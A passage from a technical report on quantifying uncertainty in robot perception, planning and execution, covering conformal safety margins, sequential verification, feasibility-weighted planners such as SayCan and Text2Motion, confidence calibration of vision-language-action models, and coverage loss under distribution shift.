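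### Margins that change along the route

A fixed margin also rules out routes the robot could have used. In some of the real layouts, the margin left only about 0.4 metres of free space in passages 1.8 metres wide. When Mei and colleagues turned the simulated chairs at random angles, the upright boxes fitted them badly and the margin rose to 1.10 metres. They then replaced the boxes with a network that estimates the distance from each point in the room to the nearest surface, and calibrated the distance at which a point counts as occupied. The robot reached its goal far more often, again without collisions.

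Kumar and colleagues use a small neural network to set a margin for each point on the route. The network takes 20 measurements, including the width of the passage and the distance to the nearest detected obstacle, and a conformal step then adjusts its margins using held-out examples. They tested the method in five simulated environments with missed glass, hidden obstacles and errors in the robot's position, first separately and then together. The position errors had a standard deviation of half a metre.

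| Method | Successful runs | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|
| No margin for uncertainty | 77.9% | None |
| One conformal margin everywhere | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| Learned margin | 91.5% | 4.5% |

The learned margin gave more successes and shorter routes than the fixed one. However, the network sets the margin using only what the sensors detected. If the lidar misses a glass wall, the area appears in the data as open space, where the network tends to set a small margin. The margins in the tests were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 metres, so they also couldn't fully compensate for a position error of half a metre.

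The guarantee is also weaker than the one for whole rooms. Kumar and colleagues calibrate on individual points, with a target of 90%, and their routes contained about 30 to 90 points. An error rate per point doesn't give an error rate per route, so no theorem supports the measured 91.5%.

The researchers applied the same idea to object detection in everyday photographs and road scenes. Coverage averaged close to 90%, but it was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones, for which they had deliberately set a lower target. In road scenes, large objects are often the closest, so errors about them leave the least time to brake.

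### Looking again when the image is doubtful

A robot can also respond to uncertainty by taking another image. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives perception and decisions separate scores, so that the robot can tell whether it needs a better view or a better plan. If the perception score falls below 0.7, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits before trying again. Once the score is high enough, the model writes a plan. A second score estimates whether the plan obeys a list of rules, such as waiting for pedestrians, and the robot carries out the plan only if that score is also at least 0.7.

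On 50 real driving scenes, looking again raised the average perception score from 0.842 to 0.936. The better images alone did little for the original model's plans, which obeyed the rules with an average probability of only 0.316. Additional training raised this to 0.933, and leaving doubtful images out of the training data raised it to 0.959. Four of the 50 plans still broke a rule, and the decision score blocked all four. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a check that catches only 47% of bad plans would catch all four about one time in twenty.

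Bhatt and colleagues describe the perception score as a lower bound on the probability that the model has identified the objects correctly. They calculate it from 3,000 labelled objects in 542 simulated driving images. As in KnowNo, each object's nonconformity is one minus the model's confidence in the correct label. The perception score for a new object is one minus the error rate at which the prediction set would shrink to the model's top label alone.

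Conformal prediction doesn't support this use of the error rate. The theorem holds for an error rate that the user fixes in advance, and here the error rate depends on the image itself. A small example shows how the score can go wrong. Suppose half of all images are blurred and half are sharp, every object is either a car or a truck, and the model's confidences are perfectly accurate:

| Image | Confidence in the two labels | Top label is right | Perception score |
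|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% of the time | 0.75 |
| Sharp | 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% of the time | 0.95 |

The perception score is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is below one minus the second-highest confidence. For a sharp image, that limit is 0.9. Every blurred example falls below it, including those the model got wrong, whose nonconformity is 0.6, so wrong answers on blurred images raise the score of a sharp image. The supposed lower bound is too high for both kinds of image, and the robot would accept blurred images even though it misreads 40% of them.

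The rule for looking again is better justified than the score. A score of at least 0.7 means that, at a fixed error rate of 30%, the prediction set contains at most one label. If engineers choose 0.7 in advance, the ordinary theorem applies, and the robot accepts a wrong label on its first look in at most 30% of cases. In driving-simulator tests, the labels were right 84.2% of the time with a threshold of 0.7 and 94.7% with a threshold of 0.9, which required an average of 3.6 extra looks instead of 1.2.

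But the 30% limit applies to a single look. A robot that keeps looking until the score is high enough gets a new chance to accept a wrong label each time. An object that the detector misses has no label, and so no low score to make the robot look again.

### How many looks are enough

A robot that looks repeatedly needs an error rate that holds however often it looks. Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, built such a test for a simulated robot on a grid. Each scan gives a noisy reading for every visible cell, centred on +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. The robot adds up the readings, giving them less weight if the sensor is noisier:

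$$E = \sum_t \frac{2Z_t}{\sigma^2},$$

where $Z_t$ is the reading in scan $t$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A strongly negative total is evidence that the cell is free. The robot enters new cells only when each total has fallen to $-\log(1/\alpha)$ or below, where $\alpha$ is the error rate allowed for one cell.

The test works because, for an occupied cell, the quantity $e^{-E}$ behaves like a player's money in a fair game. It starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 however many scans the robot takes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, so the robot can check the total after every scan without increasing its error rate. Korchi and Waga divide an allowance of 5% among all the cells on the map, which limits the chance of a collision to 5% per run.

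Dividing the allowance among the cells makes the test strict. A map of 512 by 512 cells has 262,144 cells, so each is allowed an error rate of about one in five million, and its total has to fall to −15.5. Each scan of a free cell lowers its total by $2/\sigma^2$ on average, so reaching −15.5 takes about three scans at the lowest noise level tested and 11 at the highest. Scans from earlier positions count toward these numbers.

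In 324 test runs on 18 maps, the robot reached its goal every time without a collision. It took 123 scans per run on average, compared with 224 for a robot that took four scans at each position. A robot that took one scan at each position collided in 8.6% of runs.

There were no collisions in the 108 runs at each of the three noise levels, but the true collision rate could still be above zero. If that rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in 108 runs is $(1-p)^{108}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 2.7%, so 108 runs without a collision support an upper limit of 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. All 324 runs together support a limit of 0.9%, but only for the same mixture of noise levels. Both limits are somewhat too low because each map supplied 18 of the runs, so the runs are not fully independent.

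These figures apply to a simulation in which the robot moves perfectly, knows its position and has a sensor with independent errors. When Korchi and Waga gave individual cells a lasting bias, the robot completed none of 54 runs. A glass wall could produce such a bias, because if the lidar reads the wall as free space on every scan, more scans strengthen the wrong conclusion that the space is free.

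### Hazards that the robot fails to recognise

Some areas are unsafe even though a robot could easily walk through them, such as the floor around a "wet floor" sign or an area closed off by a row of traffic cones. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that uses a vision-language model to identify areas the robot should avoid from camera images. The software marks these areas on a map and changes any command that would take the robot into them.

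CORE's safety bound allows for the model missing a hazard. If the chance of recognising the hazard in one image is $m$, and the images are independent, the chance of missing it in all $k$ images is $(1-m)^k$. CORE's model predicted unsafe areas correctly in 85% of cases on a test set of 100 images. At that rate, the chance of a miss falls from 15% after one image to about 2% after two.

Successive images of a hazard are usually similar, though, so a model that misses a sign once is likely to miss it again. The researchers therefore use a more cautious value of $m$ and reserve part of the permitted risk for places where the model can't recognise the hazard at all. They allot one third of a total permitted risk of 10% to those places and two thirds to ordinary misses.

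The bound then uses the distance $r$ to the nearest hazard that the robot hasn't detected. CORE tracks the quantity $c/(r+\ell)$, where $c$ and $\ell$ are positive constants. It grows as the hazard gets closer and reaches $c/\ell$ at contact. If the robot takes enough images to keep its expected value at or below

$$\frac{c(\delta-\gamma)}{\ell},$$

where $\delta$ is the total risk and $\gamma$ the reserved part, Ville's inequality limits the chance of entering an undetected hazard to $\delta-\gamma$. Adding the reserved part gives the total of 10%.

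The number of images the model can process before the robot crosses the safe ground around it depends on the robot's speed. The model needs 4.1 seconds per image, and the researchers assume that the robot starts with 4 metres of safe ground in every direction. At half a metre per second, the model has time for almost two images, but at one metre per second it can't finish one.

In simulation, CORE handled 93.3% of the unsafe tasks correctly, consistent with the 90% bound. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, it handled 13 of 15 correctly (86.6%), but 15 tasks are too few to show whether the bound failed. A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the reserved share instead of measuring it. If the model can't recognise the hazard in 8% of places, a reserve of 3.3% is too small. They also based $m$ on tests of whether the model named the right areas, but most of the failures on the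 real robot came from marking an area in the wrong place or misdetecting an object.

### Planning for more than one possible scene

If a robot can't determine the state of a scene, it can use a plan that works in several possible versions of it. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* describes a planner that does this. The planner queries a vision-language model about facts in the scene, and if the model responds that the image doesn't show whether a fact is true, the fact's probability stays the same. The planner lists possible scenes, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

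For the hidden bowl, the resulting plan opens the cabinet first, so it works whether or not the bowl is inside. For the book, the planner considers both that the robot is holding it and that it isn't, and chooses steps that suit either case. In simulated homes, this approach completed more tasks than a planner that assumed a single scene:

| Tasks | One scene assumed | Several scenes considered |
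|---|---|---|
| Simple | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 0% | 66.7% |

Considering several scenes didn't always produce a better first plan. Both planners' first plans were valid in 50.0% of cases on the medium tasks and 22.2% on the hard ones. Much of the advantage on these tasks must have come later, as the robot took more images and revised its plan.

The method can fail if the true scene isn't among those it considers. The paper proves that the true scene is included if the errors in the probabilities of all the facts add up to less than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives the truth a probability of 0.95 for each fact. The errors add up to 0.5 for ten facts, which meets the condition, but to 1.0 for 20 facts, which doesn't. The condition also fails if the model gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong answer for just one fact.

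More images correct such a mistake only if they tend to favour the truth. The planner multiplies the odds from successive images, so two images that each give a fact a probability of 0.8 raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.94. If, in each of ten images, the radio behind the gripper leads the model to give a probability of 0.8 that the robot is holding the book, the planner ends up with odds of about a million to one in favour of that false belief.

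## Failures in carrying out the chosen action

A household robot can detect both bowls, correctly choose the plastic one and still drop it on the way to the microwave. Such failures largely explain why KnowNo's kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly.

### Between the step and its effect

The step "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" doesn't specify where the gripper should hold the bowl or how hard it should squeeze, so the skill has to fill in these details. A firm grasp can still spoil the next step if the hand sticks out so far to one side that it hits the frame of the microwave door. The fingers also have to touch the bowl at nearly the same moment, because a finger that arrives early pushes the bowl out of place.

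Once the fingers have closed on the sides of the bowl, friction has to carry its weight. The bowl stays in the grip only if

$$2\mu F \ge m(g+a),$$

where $F$ is the force with which each finger presses, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ is the bowl's mass, $g$ is gravity (9.8 m/s²) and $a$ is the hand's upward acceleration. To hold a 0.3-kilogram bowl still, each finger needs to press with about 2.9 newtons if the bowl is dry ($\mu = 0.5$) and 7.4 newtons if it is wet ($\mu = 0.2$). A gripper that always presses with 5 newtons will hold the dry bowl and drop the wet one, although the planner may receive the same description of both.

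The arm never follows the planned path exactly, because its motors take time to respond and its joints bend slightly under load. The difference between the planned and actual positions is the tracking error. Each motor also has a maximum torque, or turning force. Supporting the arm itself takes some torque, and holding a 2-kilogram pot 0.8 metres from the shoulder adds about 16 newton-metres, twice as much as holding it at 0.4 metres. A motor at its limit can't correct the arm's position any further, so the arm sags or falls behind the planned motion.

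*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a real robot arm that learned from 120 human demonstrations to move a box under a shelf. In 80 of them the person slid the box straight under the shelf, and in the other 40 the person first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. Sliding looked smoother and took only one step, but it became unreliable when the weight inside the box was distributed differently. The camera couldn't show that change, so a planner working from images would have had no basis for choosing lifting.

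Failure rates also depend on what the robot is handling. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a Franka robot arm. The arm failed in 2 of 50 attempts to put a cup on a table, 10 of 53 attempts to put a toy duck in a cooker, and 24 of 48 attempts to fold a towel. These counts don't separate the causes of failure. A towel may stay unfolded because the cloth slipped, because the fingers caught two layers or because the VLA misjudged where the corner was. A firmer grip would help with slipping but not with a misjudged corner.

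### How small failure rates accumulate

If each of a task's $n$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. A 20-step task with a 99% success rate per step succeeds only 82% of the time. To complete 99% of such tasks, the robot would need a success rate of 99.95% per step, or one failure in about 2,000 steps.

Failures are rarely independent in practice. For example, a worn gripper pad affects every grasp in a task. If each of a task's 20 steps fails in 1% of runs, the robot can complete the task in anywhere from 80% to 99% of runs. The rate is 80% if no two steps fail in the same run, and 99% if all 20 fail in the same runs.

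Trying again helps, but only if the robot notices the failure and can undo it. A missed grasp leaves the bowl on the counter, ready for another attempt, while a dropped glass is lost. If $r$ is the share of failures that the robot both notices and can undo, one retry raises the success rate of a step to

$$p + (1-p)\,r\,p .$$

| Success rate per step | 20 steps, no retries | One retry, half of failures recoverable | One retry, all failures recoverable |
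|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 99.8% |

When each step succeeds 90% of the time, a robot that can recover from every failure finishes far more tasks than one that can recover from half. The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is too optimistic for the wet bowl. The bowl will slip again if the gripper presses with the same 5 newtons.

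### Choosing steps that the robot can carry out

A planner can reduce execution failures by avoiding steps that are likely to fail. SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), did this for a mobile robot in an office kitchen by multiplying each skill's usefulness by its chance of success. A language model estimated the usefulness, and a value function estimated the chance of success. The value function was a neural network trained on attempts that earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward was the probability of success.

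Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a usefulness of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If the first has a 10% chance of success and the second 90%, multiplying usefulness by chance of success gives scores of 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. Across 101 instructions in a practice kitchen, this weighting raised the share of correct plans from 67% to 84%.

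| Test | Correct plan | Task completed | Completed, given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice kitchen | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Drawer tasks | 100% | 33% | 33% |

(The last column again assumes that no task succeeded after a wrong plan.) The robot planned about as well in the real kitchen as in the practice kitchen, but it carried out its plans less reliably. It planned correctly for all 21 instructions involving drawers but finished only a third of the tasks. Ahn and colleagues attribute these failures to the skill that handled the drawers.

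The feasibility estimate couldn't prevent this because SayCan only uses it to rank skills. If a task requires an open drawer, "open the drawer" can have the highest score even when it will probably fail. SayCan also used value functions from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for all its skills, including those learned by copying people. For these skills, the estimate could apply to a different controller from the one moving the arm.

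SayCan, as described in 2022, also did not separately check whether a skill had worked. Its only feedback came through the value functions at the next decision, so it could miss a failed step.

### Searching for a sequence that works

Scoring one step at a time misses problems that an early choice causes later. Suppose a block is out of reach and the robot has to pull it closer with a hook. Many grasps work for picking up the hook, but only some let the arm reach the block with it. SayCan's score for "pick up the hook" doesn't distinguish between these grasps.

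Agia describes a planner called Text2Motion that deals with this by estimating the success of a whole sequence before the robot moves. Each skill has a network $Q$ that estimates its chance of success, and another network that predicts where the objects will be afterwards. The planner looks for the motion settings $a_1,\dots,a_H$, such as grasp positions and pulling distances, that maximise

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} Q_h(s_h, a_h),$$

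where $s_h$ is the predicted state before skill $h$. The planner multiplies the estimates because one failure ruins the task. A sequence with nine certain steps and one impossible step has the same sum of probabilities as ten steps at 0.9 each, but its product is 0 instead of 0.35. The formula doesn't treat the steps as unrelated, because each estimate depends on the state that the earlier steps are predicted to produce.

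The language model first translates the instruction into conditions that the software can check, such as "the blue box is on the rack", and then writes several complete plans, each a sequence of skills. The planner optimises the motions in each plan and keeps the plans predicted to meet the conditions. If no plan qualifies, the language model generates several possible next skills. The planner multiplies each skill's language-model score by that skill's feasibility score and adds the skill with the highest result to the plan. It then has the language model write complete plans again, starting from the predicted new state.

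In simulation, Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs on six tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. On the two tasks that depended most on long sequences of compatible motions, the earlier planners completed 50% to 80% of the intermediate goals but finished the task in no more than 20% of runs. Text2Motion kept its sequence of skills and only adjusted the remaining motions as it went. The earlier planners could retry failed skills, but retrying did little to repair an unsuitable earlier choice.

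The step-by-step search mattered most when the scene description didn't show that a box was out of reach. In these tasks, a version that relied only on complete plans from the language model failed to find a valid plan 80% of the time. A version that built every plan one skill at a time found a valid plan in more than 90% of cases, but completed only 40% to 60% of the tasks.

### When the feasibility estimate is wrong

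A network that estimates success can give a high score to an action unlike anything in its training data. Agia gives the example of placing a dish on the table when the robot isn't holding a dish. The planner guards against this by using eight networks for each skill and rejecting actions on which their estimates differ widely. An earlier version used a different measure of uncertainty. In a simulated packing task with objects in unfamiliar positions, some of them tipped over or behind the robot, rejecting uncertain plans greatly improved the success rate. In a task without such unfamiliar positions, it lowered the rate slightly.

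This check can't detect an error that all eight networks share. The networks for each skill learned from simulated attempts, so if the simulator makes every surface too rough, they can agree on a grasp that will slip on a real bowl. The planner also receives the objects' positions from a separate perception system and treats them as correct.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated success rate introduces another bias. Suppose ten plans each have a true success rate of 70%, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 85% on average, so the chosen plan will usually look better than it is. This gap grows as the planner compares more plans, even if each estimate is correct on average.

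None of these scores comes with a coverage guarantee, so engineers can use them to rank plans but can't treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of success.

### What confidence means for a motion

A VLA uses the same network to plan and to control movement. Its output usually can't be compared with a single correct movement, because many slightly different movements would pick up the bowl. Researchers have therefore defined the model's confidence as the estimated probability that the whole task will succeed. A well-calibrated model succeeds in 80% of the runs where its confidence is 80%.

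Some VLAs produce numbers that can serve as a first estimate of their confidence. Each command from OpenVLA, an open-source model, has seven parts, which cover the hand's position, its rotation and the opening of the gripper. The model divides each part's range into small intervals and gives every interval a probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged the probabilities of the seven chosen intervals and used the result as the model's confidence in the task.

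Such probabilities can be low for reasons unrelated to success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) points out that it doesn't matter whether the gripper is open or closed while an empty hand is moving. If demonstrators opened and closed it at random, the model will split its probability between open and closed even when the task is certain to succeed.

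To compare predicted with observed success, researchers sort the runs into groups with similar confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\big|,$$

where group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ runs. If the model reports 80% confidence in 100 runs and succeeds in 60 of them, the gap for that group is 0.2.

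A model can have a low calibration error and still be unable to distinguish good runs from bad ones. A robot that succeeds in 90% of runs could report 90% confidence every time and have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help predict which runs would fail. The Brier score, the average of $(c-y)^2$ for confidence $c$ and outcome $y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), is more informative because it measures both calibration and how well the confidence separates successes from failures. Reporting 90% every time gives this robot a Brier score of 0.09, while a perfect predictor would score 0.

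Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, running each model 500 times on each task set. OpenVLA and one other model tended to have lower calibration error on the tasks they did well. The other two showed no clear pattern. The researchers suggest this is because those two encode movements in a compressed form, so their probabilities relate less directly to what the arm does.

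Calibration also changed over the course of a task. It improved sharply over roughly the first half, as the robot gathered more information, and then levelled off or got worse. Late in a failed run, the model may still give its next small movement a high probability even though the task can no longer succeed. An estimate based on movement probabilities is therefore least reliable at the start, before the robot has touched anything, and near the end.

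Zollo and Zemel also tried two corrections that require few resources. The first averages the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot carries out the original. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The second uses runs with known outcomes to adjust the confidence for each part of the movement separately. Some parts had up to twice the calibration error of others, and in some cases adjusting them separately left almost 20% less overall error than using one adjustment for all parts.

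### Learning to predict success from past runs

Another approach is to train a separate predictor on runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. Each run has only one label, which makes the early steps hard to judge. If a robot grips a bowl cleanly and then drops it at the microwave door, ordinary training sets the target success probability for the clean grip to 0 because the run failed.

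Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning. They train each prediction to match the one a step later, and only the last prediction to match the outcome. For a run with $T$ steps and outcome $y$, the training error is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2+\big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2,$$

where $f(h_t)$ is the predicted chance of success given everything up to step $t$. (A periodically updated copy of the network supplies the later prediction, which keeps the training stable.) The clean grip now gets its target from the state that follows it. If most runs that pass through similar states succeed, the target stays high despite this one failure. The paper also proves that the predictor with the best possible Brier score is a value function, the same kind of quantity that SayCan uses to judge its skills.

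The researchers tested the method on recorded runs of a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 pick-and-place tasks. It improved the Brier score of SAFE-RNN, an existing predictor, from 0.288 to 0.215 on tasks that SAFE-RNN hadn't seen in training. Because half of the runs succeeded, always predicting a 50% chance of success would score 0.25. The original predictor did worse than that, and the improved version did only modestly better.

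On recordings from a WidowX arm, the method lowered the score for unseen tasks from 0.213 to 0.153, where lower is better. On one simulated set of unseen tasks, however, it made the same predictor slightly worse. Predictors also transferred poorly between environments. One trained on LIBERO scored 0.413 on the WidowX arm.

A success predictor can also help choose movements. In simulation, the software sampled ten possible movements at each step, simulated the result of each and chose the one with the highest predicted success. OpenVLA then succeeded in 55% of runs on three unseen tasks, compared with 50% when the predictor had ordinary training. A real robot would need an accurate model of its surroundings to do the same, because it can't try each movement and undo it before choosing.

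Many newer VLAs generate a smooth trajectory without assigning probabilities to intervals, so there are no such probabilities to average. VLAConf, the method of Huang and colleagues, instead measures how familiar the model's internal signals are from successful demonstrations. During training, the software gives every moment in the demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s, and a small network learns to predict the list from the internal signals. The network can learn the list exactly if a situation occurs only once, but if it occurs $n$ times with $n$ different lists, the best prediction is their average, and the expected square of each entry is $1/n$. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation.

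The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suggests a failure after a lift. Finally, the method fits a two-parameter curve to runs with known outcomes and uses it to convert the familiarity score into a probability of success.

In simulation with the model π0.5, VLAConf had a higher calibration error than a constant guess (0.062 against 0.017) but a better Brier score (0.068 against 0.094). It also ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 87.6% of the time, while a constant guess can't rank them. This is good evidence that the internal signals contain information about success, at least in simulation.

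The evidence from the real arm is much weaker. The table compares VLAConf's Brier scores with those from always predicting each task's overall success rate.

| Real-robot task | VLAConf | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck in cooker | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Folding a towel | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf did no better than the constant guess on any of the three tasks. The comparison slightly favors the constant guess, which uses a success rate known only after the runs. With about 50 runs per task, small differences may also be due to chance. Still, these scores don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the confidence remains informative on the real robot. VLAConf's average score is worse for towels than for cups, but this reflects how often the robot fails at each task and doesn't show that the method can identify which towel runs will fail.

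### Keeping a margin around the planned path

To prevent collisions, engineers don't have to predict whether a motion will succeed. They can limit how far the robot may stray from its path and keep that much extra space free. Let $p(t)$ be the planned position of the robot's centre at time $t$, $x(t)$ its actual position and $\delta$ the largest tracking error:

$$\|x(t)-p(t)\| \le \delta \quad\text{for all } t .$$

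If the robot is round with radius $r$, the planner enlarges every obstacle by $r+\delta$ and keeps the planned path outside the enlarged obstacles. The actual distance from the robot's centre to any obstacle is then at least the planned distance minus $\delta$, which is more than $r$, so the robot doesn't touch any of them.

For a robot with a radius of 25 centimetres and a tracking error of at most 5 centimetres, the planner expands obstacles by 30 centimetres on each side. A doorway 70 centimetres wide then leaves a strip 10 centimetres wide for the robot's centre. If the tracking error could reach 10 centimetres, the strip would disappear and the planner would have to find another route. Any margin for perception errors is additional, because the detector may have put the door frame in the wrong place.

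The value of $\delta$ often comes from a model of the robot. Suppose the controller steers the robot back towards its path at a speed of $k$ times its distance $e$ from the path, while disturbances push it away at a speed of at most $D$. The distance then changes according to

$$\dot e = -k e + d, \qquad |d| \le D,$$

and a robot that starts on the path never gets further from it than $D/k$. With $k$ equal to 2 per second and disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second, $\delta$ is 5 centimetres.

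This limit is only as reliable as the value of $D$. If a heavy load or a wet floor pushes the robot sideways at 0.3 metres per second, it can drift 15 centimetres from its path and hit a door frame that the planned path cleared by just over 5 centimetres. Wheel slip can be worse, because many robots estimate their position partly by counting wheel turns, and a wheel spinning without grip adds distance that the robot hasn't travelled. The controller corrects only the error it can measure, so the real error can keep growing until another sensor reveals it.

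Arms have the same problem. If the controller holds the hand in place like a spring with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, an unexpected extra kilogram makes the hand sag by about 2 centimetres. An object can also move within the grip while the arm follows its path perfectly, so a limit on the arm's tracking error doesn't cover this movement. If a spatula extends 30 centimetres from the fingers and turns by 20 degrees, its tip moves by about 10 centimetres.

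Engineers can also set the margin $\delta$ by conformal prediction, using the largest deviation in each calibration run as that run's nonconformity score. But if the gripper was empty in all those runs, $\delta$ does not account for how much the arm sags when it holds a full saucepan.

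## Conditions that differ from the calibration data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers calibrate a system and those in which it runs. For example, they might calibrate an arm with an empty gripper and then have it carry a full saucepan. Such a shift can weaken every conformal guarantee described so far, whether the threshold applies to a language model's answers, the boxes around chairs or the path of an arm.

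With 400 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 361st smallest score. If the saucepan makes large deviations more common, more than 10% of new scores can land above that threshold. The threshold itself doesn't move, because it depends only on the old scores. (If the new conditions are easier, coverage rises instead, and the robot is more cautious than it needs to be.)

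### Why robots are especially exposed

Measurements taken during a single robot run depend on each other. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 6,000 in ten minutes, but successive images are nearly identical, so they contain far less information than 6,000 independent examples. A calibration set built from these images covers a few rooms in great detail and omits others. KnowNo avoids the problem by counting a whole task as one example. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does the same for teams of robots, whose errors are linked because the robots share measurements and react to one another. If a mission requires four of five robots to keep track of a target, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five tracking errors.

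A robot's conditions also change when it moves differently, because it then sees different things and fails in different ways, even if its surroundings stay the same. This is called closed-loop shift. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* while trying to make a simulated quadcopter safer. The drone had to cross a room with four obstacles unknown to its planner, and it crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers recorded its position, orientation and velocity at 25 crashes, then used conformal prediction to mark out a region around those states that would contain at least 90% of future crashes.

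When they made the planner avoid this region, the drone still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly at the corners of the obstacles. The 90% applied to crashes under the old planner. A drone that stays out of the region can't crash inside it, so the region covered none of the new crashes. The crash rate fell to 14% when the researchers kept the old planner until its predicted path entered the region, then switched to a backup that steered towards an earlier safe flight. Until the switch, the flights resembled those in the calibration data. Dixit and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by choosing a margin that worked from every sampled viewpoint, whatever route the robot took.

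Another difficulty is that people react to the robot. A self-driving car can keep a margin around a pedestrian's predicted path, based on how far pedestrians have strayed from such predictions before. But how far they stray depends partly on how the car drives, which changes with the margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Data on people crossing in front of a slow car, for example, doesn't describe people facing a car that is speeding up.

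### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance $d$ between two distributions is the most that the probability of any one event can differ between them. If 5% of a robot's new tasks are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, and the other 95% are distributed like the calibration tasks, $d$ is 0.05.

Feldman and colleagues use a bound from earlier work on conformal prediction. For $N$ calibration examples and a chosen error rate $\epsilon$,

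$$\text{error rate under shift} \;\le\; \epsilon + \frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2).$$

With a target error rate of 10%, a distance of 0.05 and 400 examples, the second term is 400/401 × (0.1 − 0.0025), or about 0.097. The actual error rate can therefore rise to about 19.7%, nearly twice the target.

The term $2d-d^2$ comes from swapping the new case with a calibration example. Without a shift, the swap would make no statistical difference. With a shift, each of the two cases can be treated as a draw from the other's distribution with probability $1-d$, and both can with probability $(1-d)^2$. The swap therefore makes a difference with probability at most $1-(1-d)^2$, which equals $2d-d^2$. The factor $N/(N+1)$ accounts for the one in $N+1$ positions where the new case stays in place.

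A tighter bound holds if the new case is independent of the calibration set. Computing the threshold fixes which cases it covers. By the definition of $d$, the total probability of those cases can fall by at most $d$ when conditions change. The error rate, averaged over calibration sets, is therefore at most $\epsilon+d$, or 15% in the example.

| Distance $d$ | Bound with $2d-d^2$ | Bound with $d$ |
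|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.0% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 19.7% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 29.0% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 45.9% | 30% |

A shift matters proportionally more when the target error rate is low. If the user asks for an error rate of 1%, a distance of 0.05 can raise it to 6% even under the tighter bound.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and the actual loss can be much smaller. Feldman and colleagues tested this with a warning system calibrated to miss at most 5% of a drone's crashes. They changed where the drone started, which changed how often it hit the obstacles on each side of the room. When the calibration set included crashes on both sides, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix they tried. When it included crashes on only one side, the miss rate rose sharply as crashes on the other side became more common. In this test, the miss rate depended much more on whether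 a type of failure appeared in the calibration set than on how often it appeared.

### Why the size of the shift is rarely known

Calculating $d$ exactly requires knowing the probability of every possible event in both the old and the new conditions. For camera images, no realistic number of samples would be enough to estimate those probabilities. Engineers can simplify the problem by comparing only the nonconformity scores, because the distance between the scores is never greater than the distance between the cases. But scoring the new cases requires their correct answers, and engineers who had enough of those could recalibrate instead of using the bound.

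The calculation is easier when only the mix of known types changes. If type $k$ made up a share $w_k$ of the calibration cases and makes up $\tilde w_k$ of the new ones, and the cases within each type stay the same, then

$$d \le \tfrac12 \sum_k |w_k-\tilde w_k| .$$

KnowNo's kitchen tasks came in seven equally common types. If plain requests for a drink doubled to two sevenths of all tasks and the other types became less common, the distance between the calibration tasks and the new ones would be at most one seventh, or about 0.14. An error rate of 15% could then rise to about 29%. Engineers can measure such a shift only for types of task they have thought of.

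Changing users can also cause a shift, since one person may consider a flight unsafe that another accepts. Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a region on each person's labels and checking how much of the other person's data it covers. If they disagree, the system can keep both regions and give a warning in either.

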